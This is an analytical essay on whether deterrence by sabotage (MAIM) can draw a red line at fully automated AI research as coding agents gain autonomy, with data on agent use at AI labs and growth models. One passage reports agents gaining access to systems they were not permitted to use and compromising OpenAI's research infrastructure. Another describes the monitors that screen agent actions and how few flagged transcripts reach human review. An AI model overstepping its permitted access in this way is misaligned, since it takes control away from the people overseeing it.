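# Can deterrence draw a line on AI research automation that advances gradually through coding agents?

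## What a deterrence threshold must do, and why one was proposed for automated AI research

In March 2025 three authors proposed that states deter one another from handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. One objection is that the handover has no visible beginning, because ordinary coding tools progress gradually from autocomplete to assistants to agents that write, run and correct programs over many steps without prompting. There may be no step distinct enough for a rival state to threaten action over it, or to carry out the threat.

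Deterrence means dissuading another party from doing something by threatening harmful consequences if it does. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lays out the relevant terms. MIRI writes as a critic and would prefer a regime that stops states well short of advanced AI. The deterrer is the state that makes a threat, and the deterred is the state whose conduct the threat is meant to change. The threshold, usually called a red line, is a stated or understood point whose crossing triggers the response. A threat is credible when the deterred believes that the deterrer can carry it out and would do so despite the harm to itself.

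MIRI uses Taiwan as an example. To deter China from invading, the United States threatens, without quite promising, military intervention and severe economic penalties. Washington calls this policy "strategic ambiguity", but the ambiguity is almost entirely about how the United States would respond. The implicit line is the start of a large-scale attack, which both governments would recognise. Automated research poses a less familiar problem because the act to be deterred is itself vague.

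Deterrence also comes in two kinds. A state deters by denial when it makes the unwanted act likely to fail, for instance by arming an ally so that an invasion would stall. It deters by punishment when it threatens to leave the other side worse off even if the act succeeds, as with sanctions after a war of conquest. Strategists tend to regard credible denial as more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. MAIM is mainly a threat of denial, since sabotage is supposed to stop the project from succeeding. A state that threatens sabotage therefore has to recognise the project while it can still be stopped, whereas a state that threatens punishment can in principle wait until the offence is complete.

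### Why rivals would sabotage, and why the authors chose full automation

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It concerns AI that would far surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that hurries to build such a system may lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and directly threaten the survival of every other state. Because both outcomes endanger rival states, they have reason to disrupt the project before it finishes.

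Hendrycks and his co-authors also think that disruption would be fairly easy. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a condensed statement of the argument (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), lists methods ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model, to physical damage that disables the infrastructure. The full paper arranges such methods on an escalation ladder, from small, covert attacks at the bottom to open hostilities that extend beyond AI at the top. Escalating in steps gives the target a chance to back down before things get worse. At the top of the ladder, MAIM shifts from denial to punishment, because attacking assets unrelated to AI does not make an AI project fail.

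The paper that proposed MAIM also claims that it already describes the leading AI powers' current position. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes two claims. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the view that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to raise their capabilities slowly together, with both under threat of sabotage, and that well-meaning people should try to bring this about. The original paper defended both claims.

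The objection from gradualness is stronger against the recommendation than against the prediction. The prediction might come true without a stated threshold, because a frightened government can sabotage a rival's project without ever having said what would provoke it. But this would be prevention, whereas deterrence has to change what the rival does beforehand. The recommendation asks two governments to keep going up to some point and no further, which they can hardly do without a shared idea of where that point is. The proposal is inconsistent about whether it means deterrence or prevention. In the paper, states "may threaten to sabotage" rival projects, but in the condensed version they "may preventively sabotage" them.

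As the thing to deter, the authors single out what they call an "intelligence recursion". They mean fully automated AI research, "distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". In AI-assisted research people still direct the work, and AI systems do part of it: a person picks the question, an AI system writes the code for the experiment, a person decides what the result is worth. In fully automated research AI systems develop their successors without people doing or directing the work. Each generation of systems then builds the next, and the pace no longer depends on how many researchers a laboratory can hire or how long they stay awake. (The phrase "recursive self-improvement" turns up in the same debates for both situations, which causes a good deal of talking past one another.)

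In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gives "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. He calls this kind of recursion the most credible path to superintelligence, and says that it would likely take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

A line at fully automated AI research is appealing because it would leave ordinary AI development alone, including the coding tools that companies sell today, and forbid only the activity that the line's proponents expect to produce the decisive jump. If that activity also needs thousands of AI systems running for months, it should leave traces. However, the example combines two different criteria. The number of systems is a physical fact about computers that an intelligence service might estimate from outside. "Fully" means that no people are involved, which an intelligence service could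 not infer from the scale of the operation. A laboratory could run thousands of agents under a handful of supervisors, and whether it had crossed the line would then depend on what the supervisors actually did.

Outside that example, the trigger is even less specific. MIRI finds that *Superintelligence Strategy* directs its threat at "destabilizing AI projects", those that could upset the balance of power, without defining precisely which projects count. An appendix lists some "critical capabilities", including fully autonomous AI research, highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology.

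### The seven conditions

MIRI distils the literature on deterrence into a checklist. For a threat to work:

1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly.
4. The deterrer credibly has the capability to respond.
5. The deterrer credibly has the will to respond.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the deterred state could gain.
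7. The deterred state is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

MIRI doubts that MAIM meets the conditions on capability, will and cost, for reasons that would hold even if automation arrived suddenly. Developers who discover sabotage in a training run can return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of those it could have reached, and AI hardware is more varied and more widely spread. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author has seen, the American and Chinese sides regularly slowed each other's projects through sabotage but did not stop them. These games are a small sample, as the author admits, and weak evidence about real states. Still, if sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter a government that believes it could achieve world dominance. MIRI sees arguments both ways on responsiveness,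 since the prospect of losing a vast investment might well restrain cautious leaders, but fear of a rival might equally make them reckless.

These are serious problems for MAIM, but they are separate from the objection about coding tools, which concerns the line a rival must not cross. Even a deterrer with perfect weapons and the will to use them would have to know when to do so, and its rival would have to know what to avoid.

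The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing the line. A line fails this condition if a state can reach the forbidden result by another route, such as getting to superintelligence with people still nominally in charge of the research. It also fails in practice if it lies so close to the result that crossing it and succeeding are nearly the same event. On this second point, MIRI argues that reacting only once a rival has deployed systems capable of a recursion is about as late as anyone could react. It borrows the term "breakout" from nuclear arms control, where it means the dash from permitted activity to a usable bomb. In MIRI's version, the permitted activity is autonomous software development, the equivalent of the bomb might be a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, and the distance between them is very short.

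How much this matters depends on speed. Hendrycks expects a recursion to last months, and MIRI replies that others find a much faster one plausible, too fast for a rival to identify and respond to. Neither cites a measurement, and it is hard to see what they could cite, since nobody has done this yet. This worry differs from the one about gradualness, where a rival has plenty of time but no signal to act on. A sudden recursion would send a strong signal but leave no time to respond. Both problems could occur together, and a long smooth approach followed by a short final stretch would be the hardest case for a deterrer.

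The deterrer must be able to tell accurately, from outside, when the threshold has been crossed, because a false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. MIRI gives several reasons to expect this to be difficult. AI systems advance broadly, so a model that a company builds to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be even at something as narrow as finding software vulnerabilities. A model's abilities can also grow after its main training, through further training or through "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, so an evaluation may understate what the same model can do months later. These problems are hard for the developers themselves, and a foreign government has to track the same changes from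 a distance, partly through espionage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* answers that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not depend on spying alone. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs a line it can monitor before it can make the threat, and it needs inspections before it can monitor the line. The argument seems somewhat less circular than that, because the paper claims that inspections would add to espionage. If espionage alone could support a first, cruder threat, inspections might follow and make the threat more precise. That would depend on how much a spy could learn about who, or what, is directing the research inside a rival's laboratory. MIRI's own solution is for states to threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI development, which it describes as apparently unprecedented and close to blackmail.

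**Both sides must understand the line.** The deterred state can only stay behind a line if it knows where the line is. Both governments must be able to apply the wording to the same facts and reach the same answer, before the event and while suspicious of each other. "Do not launch a large-scale attack on Taiwan" easily meets this standard. "Do not fully automate AI research" is clear at the extremes but not in between, where a laboratory hands over a little more work to AI each month. MIRI expects the help that AI gives researchers to increase smoothly, which would let a state approach the forbidden result through steps each too small to justify the response, a tactic known as salami slicing. MAIM's original proponents have since defended lines that are less than precise.

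Satisfying all three of these at once is difficult. Drawing the line well before full automation gives the deterrer more time and a rival fewer ways around it. But because AI advances so broadly, a line drawn there also covers a great deal of ordinary software work, and *Superintelligence Strategy* seems to offer the benefits of continued AI progress without the escalation. Moving the line later to spare that work puts it right next to the event it was supposed to prevent.

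### Who has taken up sabotage since

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the most prominent recent treatment, *Superpowers and AGI*, on 27 August 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, asks what the United States and China would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were imminent or already existed. Where one state is ahead, his options include trying to sabotage its systems "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The last option, which Stokes calls the most dangerous, is to destroy things with missiles and bombs.

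Stokes is concerned with how the United States might stop China from reaching AGI first, while in MAIM each side holds the other back. His trigger is also different. It is AGI, which his report describes as systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. This is a vaguer red line than Hendrycks's fleet, because "a wide variety" has no clear boundary. Stokes seems well aware of the difficulty. In his executive summary, he divides the choices into four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it, and warns that the phases may blur if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". He leaves open when the United States should intervene, and recommends that Washington develop ways to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, and run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might act. At an online event after publication, he added that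 American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening.

The summary also says that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would have to find a useful and affordable way to apply it, and might fail. If that is right, a rival has less reason to strike at the first warning sign than the MAIM proposal assumes.

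The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded furiously to the report in *Military strikes on China's data centers*. It likened talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warned of what follows once a country's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs can count as a "strategic threat". A newspaper's polemic is poor evidence of what Beijing privately thinks, but it suggests that a target can take a threat without a definite trigger as a threat against computing in general. A government that takes it that way doesn't learn what it is supposed to refrain from doing.

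Other proposals take different approaches. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* (2026) would have states declare in advance their thresholds for intervention and how they would escalate, and use these declarations to win support abroad. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organisation RAND, want to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress. In a letter of July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies said that their industry was close to fully automating its research, and asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination. A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) starts from this letter and recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to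 develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying them.

As far as public reporting shows, no government had publicly adopted a threshold for automated AI research by early October 2026. Some governments may have one in private, but a secret threshold cannot deter anyone.

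## From autocomplete to autonomous agents: how coding tools took over parts of AI research

Most experiments in AI research are computer programs. To test whether a model learns faster when its training text comes in a different order, a researcher has to write code that reorders the text, start a training run, fix whatever breaks, and compare the result with a model trained on the original order. Because this work is done in software, unlike a chemist's lab work, tools built for ordinary programmers were useful to AI researchers too. A state that wants to know how far a rival has automated its AI research has to start by looking at products that any software company can buy.

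Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work of building a model into engineering and research in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses a finer division from the research institute Epoch AI, with six stages: deciding what to work on, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating the findings.

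Coding tools entered AI research in the building phase and then spread to other phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents by these phases. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August every kind of activity had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

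Software work also involves much more than writing new programs. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People used 26% of the sessions to fix code, 25% to write it and 17% to operate software. These users had many kinds of jobs, so the proportions inside an AI laboratory may differ. But an agent that can fix a website can often fix a training program too, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also treats software engineering as a key component of AI research and development.

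*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a workshop it held in July 2025, mentions observers who regard AI in research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools". CSET defines the automation of AI research as any use of AI that accelerates the research, and by that definition automation began with autocomplete.

### One fault, from autocomplete to a team of agents

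Suppose a program for training a language model runs well for six hours and then fails. The loss, a number that tracks how wrong the model's predictions are, turns into an error value, and all the computing after that point is wasted. This happens because the program averages the loss over the usable words in each batch of text, and one batch in several hundred thousand has none, so the program divides by zero. The fix takes one line of code, but finding the problem could take a day.

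The earliest of these tools predict the rest of the line that a programmer is typing. The best-known example is GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021. If a training run fails because of a division by zero, the researcher still has to read the logs, find the bad batch, identify the division as the cause and start typing a check for zero. The tool then suggests the rest of the line, which the researcher reads immediately and accepts or ignores. Because the tool can change only the text at the cursor and has no information about the failed run, it saves perhaps ten seconds after the researcher has done the hard part.

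A chat assistant can help before the researcher knows the cause of the error. The researcher pastes in the error message and the function that computes the loss, and asks what might be wrong. The assistant suggests several causes, such as division by zero, and rewrites the whole function. The researcher has to choose what to show the assistant, run the new code because the assistant can't, and return with the next error message if the first guess fails. Anthropic's staff began using early chatbots in 2023, mostly to generate short pieces of code that they copied into a text editor. Assistants inside the editor can read other files in the project and propose changes in place, which removes the copying and pasting, but a person still approves each change and runs the program.

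Coding agents took over that back-and-forth. Software teams divide their work into tickets, short written descriptions of a fault or a request, and an agent can take a whole ticket. The researcher writes that training fails after several hours and attaches the log. The agent searches the code, writes a small program that reproduces the failure, changes the function, adds a test to catch the fault if it returns, and reruns the tests until they pass. It needs a copy of the code and permission to run programs, usually in an isolated environment. A person typically reads the change before it joins the shared code.

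AI is taking over part of even this last check. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can be merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

When a training run keeps crashing, the researcher may not know whether the fault is in the code. It could be in the data, the hardware or a machine setting, and finding it then takes experiments. An agent that runs these experiments needs access to the cluster, the linked computers used for training. It starts short runs, changes one thing at a time and watches which runs fail, perhaps for hours. The researcher sets the goal and later judges whether the agent's explanation holds up and the crashes have stopped.

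Anthropic describes a real case of this. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested environment settings one by one, found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic picked this example, so it is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, but it does show how much access an engineer was willing to give.

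When many agents work in parallel, a person may not even start the task. An agent that watches training runs could notice the error value and pass the problem to others, with separate agents examining the data, looking for faulty hardware, drafting the repair and reviewing it. In the morning, the researcher would find a request for permission to restart the run. The parts of this arrangement already exist. Anthropic says its agents can hand hours of work to other agents, and OpenAI counts the "subagents" that its researchers' agents create.

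At this scale, people check very little of the work directly. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. An automatic monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000 actions. Another system checks transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further review, and people see about 50 of those.

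Agents can also gain access to systems they aren't permitted to use. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its training ran, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. A company can therefore take autonomy away from its agents within a day.

The repair is the same single line of code however the laboratory handles the fault. A spy who stole the corrected program could not tell from it whether a researcher had found the bug with autocomplete or an agent had fixed it while the researcher slept. In every case, people decided beforehand that the model was worth training and would decide afterwards what the results meant.

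### Benchmarks and time horizons

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, is the best-known measure of the move from completing lines of code to finishing whole tasks. A model is given the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. The best model at launch solved 1.96% of the problems. Anthropic says that within about two years models had saturated the benchmark, scoring so close to the maximum that it could no longer distinguish between them.

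In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of SWE-bench problems vetted by human programmers. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Of 138 problems it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These defects can't account for the whole rise from 1.96%, but they make the later scores hard to interpret, since memorization could raise a score and faulty tests could lower it.

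METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Anthropic's account of these results, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. METR has revised its method, and its January 2026 table puts Sonnet 3.7 at 60 minutes, but this hardly changes the trend. Anthropic says horizons used to double every seven months and now double roughly every four.

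An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, so the figure doesn't mean that it can safely take over a day and a half of a person's work. The agent itself may finish or fail much sooner than 12 hours. The tasks also need a clear way to tell success from failure, which much real research lacks. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours, or about two working days, unreliable with its present set of tasks, whereas a research project can take months.

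Agents have also become better at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a gain in real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The difference between models on the same exercise is still striking, and the exercise is a small version of the work researchers do once someone else has set the question.

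### Who writes the code

Companies more often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at more than a quarter of new code in October 2024, and Chan and colleagues give 50% in March 2026. At Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. One employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

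The amount of code engineers merge has also risen. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged about the same number of lines a day from 2021 to 2024. That number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because a line count measures only quantity.

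Line counts are also a weak measure of how automated research is because they don't show who had the idea. If Claude writes all the code for an experiment, the AI-written share is 100% whether a researcher dictated every detail or an agent thought of the experiment itself. The share can therefore approach 100% while people are still directing everything, and it would barely change if agents later took over that role.

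A rival could not learn much about the laboratories from public data either. By mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. Anthropic, which makes the tool, was relying on it far more heavily than the programmers whose work is public.

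As agents write more code, human review has become a bottleneck, according to Anthropic. The company expects its staff to stop writing code altogether once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing it. If they can't keep up, either the whole process will slow down or AI will have to do more of the reviewing.

### What Anthropic means by "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that is meant to measure who directs the work as well as who writes the code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does it with no person involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads". Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was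 at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3.

The scale's term "leads" is misleading. At that level, Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish after a person gives it a high-level instruction, and the person supervises. In ordinary speech, the person would be leading and Claude would be doing the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at AL5 would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic said that Claude had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

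The 26% therefore measures how much work is delegated, not how close the company is to fully automated research. All of it is still AI-assisted research, and the index could reach 100% at "leads" with a person involved in every task.

The measurement is also fairly rough. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work AI produced is risky. A model might rate other models' contributions generously. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too big to be entirely an artefact of the ratings, especially as the code figures also rose, but the exact number is unreliable. Another laboratory that applied the scale to its own records might well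 get a different number for similar work.

On 6 September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified pieces of research at a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, also working under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

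By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI computation a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, their total running time had been less than total human working time.

That figure amounts to less than three extra colleagues for every researcher. OpenAI bases it on an eight-hour day. If it simply divides running time by eight, one agent running around the clock counts as three workdays, and the company's average comes to little more than one such agent per person. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the related point that the number reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends the night pursuing a mistaken idea adds as much to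 the total as one that solves the problem.

### Where people still have to step in

OpenAI's data also provide the clearest evidence that people are still needed during tasks, as well as at the start and the end. The company used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at researchers' requests. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for both easier and harder tasks. But among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, OpenAI found that over half needed at least one human intervention.

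This count does not distinguish brief clarifications from rescues, and it leaves out failed tasks. Still, slightly under half of the successful tasks of that length received no help, which is a lot of unattended work for a technology that five years earlier could only offer to finish a line of code. Anthropic reports the same trend. On the most open-ended tasks its staff give to Claude Code, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, with Claude judging whether each session had succeeded without corrections. In February, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, had already found Claude Code working on its own for longer.

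Anthropic has also tested agents on research, as opposed to engineering. In April 2026 it published an experiment in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings through a common forum, according to The Next Web. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. It says that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, with roughly $18,000 of computing.

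The agents proposed and designed every experiment, so they did some of what Anthropic classes as research. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those the company sells. An agent with a score to aim at can try an idea, check whether the score rises and try again, much as it does with a failing test. When there is no score, somebody has to judge whether an answer is any good, and much of the remaining human contribution seems to be that judgement.

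This may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened before, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude is getting better at spotting researchers' mistakes, but it is still some way from matching a good researcher's best decisions.

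The most thorough outside review came in November from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research with access to staff and unpublished data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people were still in control and that AI was speeding up the work largely because researchers used it as an assistant. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had also concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

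Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even its own and Anthropic's researchers, who saw all of it, remained significantly uncertain about what it meant. A rival government would have much less access than METR had, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep that access limited.

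## Does the path contain a natural break?

Coding tools have advanced gradually, but the automation of research could still include a sudden change. Three things are changing together: what AI systems can do, how much work people let them do unchecked, and the resulting speed of research. A rival state has most reason to fear the speed, because a laboratory could get out of reach before anyone reacts. If research accelerated abruptly at some point, a deterrer could draw its line there, and the other side would at least understand why.

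Capability has risen fairly steadily by the best available measure, the length of the tasks that models complete. Delegation is harder to predict because it depends on people's decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "automatability" from automation. AI research is automatable once AI systems can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company may keep its researchers well after that because it is slow to change or a regulator insists. If it then stopped asking them to approve experiments, the amount of unchecked work would jump within a week, even though the systems had not changed.

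The speed of research depends on both capability and delegation, but not in proportion to either. A small change in what people still do can multiply that speed or hardly affect it. Two simple models illustrate when each happens, using round numbers that are not forecasts.

### The last slow step

Suppose a research project takes 100 working hours. AI systems take over 80 of those hours and work ten times faster than people, so the 80 hours shrink to 8, while the other 20 stay as they were. The project now takes 28 hours, and research runs about 3.6 times faster than it did without AI. In general, if AI does a share f of the work at s times human speed, and people do the rest at their old pace, then

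speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. For research, it gives these speed-ups:

| Share of the work automated (f) | AI works 10 times faster | AI works 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

While people still do a fifth of the work, making AI a hundred times faster raises the speed-up only from 3.6 to 5.0, because the 20 human hours take up nearly all the remaining time. Handing the last 1% of the work to AI makes research about 9% faster if AI works ten times faster than people, but eleven times faster if AI works a thousand times faster than people. The best argument for putting the line at full automation is that years of faster AI might barely affect the pace of research until the last human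 step disappears.

A thousandfold increase in the number of researchers is conceivable. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. Research would speed up by less than a factor of a thousand, though, because the researchers would duplicate one another's work and some problems can't be split up.

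Even with the larger factor, the table makes the rise look more abrupt than it is. Between 99% and 100%, the speed-up passes through intermediate values, such as about 500 at 99.9%. As long as AI is much faster than people, halving the human share nearly doubles the speed of research. A laboratory that halved the human share every six months would see its research speed double about every six months until AI's own speed became the limit. That would be alarming, but no single month would stand out. Research speed would jump only if people handed over the remaining work all at once, so any break would come from a management decision. A foreign intelligence service would have to learn of that decision, because the technology might look the same the day before and the day after.

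The formula also treats research as a fixed list of tasks done one after another, but other slow steps may remain after the last human task is automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that training runs can take three months or more. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its time waiting for such runs, it can't become more than ten times faster, even if it automates everything else. It might avoid some of the delay, for instance by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much that would help.

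### When progress speeds itself up

Amdahl's law takes the speed of the AI as given, but AI research produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. To see whether this loop accelerates progress, we define A as software efficiency, or how much AI work a laboratory gets from a fixed amount of computing power. We hold the number of computers and human researchers constant, so any acceleration must come from the software.

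Three numbers then determine what happens:

- φ is the weight of automated work in research. If automated researchers become 1% more productive, total research effort rises by φ%.
- λ is the return to research effort. If effort rises by 1%, discoveries come λ% faster.
- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each 1% gain in efficiency uses up some easy improvements and lowers the growth rate by β%.

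A 1% rise in A therefore raises the growth rate by φλ% through extra research and lowers it by β% through the scarcity of ideas, so A's growth rate is proportional to A^(φλ−β). Growth slows with each advance when the exponent is negative and accelerates once it is positive, which happens when φ exceeds β/λ.

If λ/β is 1.25, the threshold is φ = 0.8, so growth would start to accelerate while human work still had a fifth of the weight. If λ/β is below 1, φ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible in this model, and progress would slow down even if research were fully automated. Depending on λ/β, then, the threshold may fall well short of full automation or may not exist.

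The crossing would also be hard to notice. If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling of efficiency lowers its growth rate by about 7% when φ is 0.7, leaves it unchanged when φ is 0.8, and raises it by about 7% when φ is 0.9. As φ passes 0.8, a slow decline in the growth rate therefore becomes a slow rise. If efficiency were tripling every year when φ reached 0.9, and φ then stayed there, the growth rate would take about four and a half years to double. φ would probably keep rising, which would shorten the wait, but growth would still look normal in the month φ passed 0.8.

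We can't infer φ from the statistics that companies publish either. The share of code that AI writes isn't φ, because AI can write code for ideas that people had. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the weight of each input equals its share of research spending. φ would then be the share spent on running AI systems that do research, but they found no public data on this. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That doesn't help much without the starting level, since a hundredfold rise from 0.01% is still only 1%.

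Keeping φ constant as AI improves tends to overstate acceleration. If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks limit research more and more as AI speeds up everything else, so φ falls unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold and then drop back below it. Holding computing power constant may understate acceleration, since a company with better AI can earn more money and buy more computers. If the computing needed for experiments has a fixed weight of one-third, and better software doesn't reduce the amount each experiment needs, φ can't exceed two-thirds even if AI replaces every researcher.

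### Where the threshold might lie

The equation is a version of one that the economist Charles Jones developed to describe innovation in general. Cunningham and colleagues also build on Jones's equation. They look for the point at which AI progress would accelerate with no growth in staff or computing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

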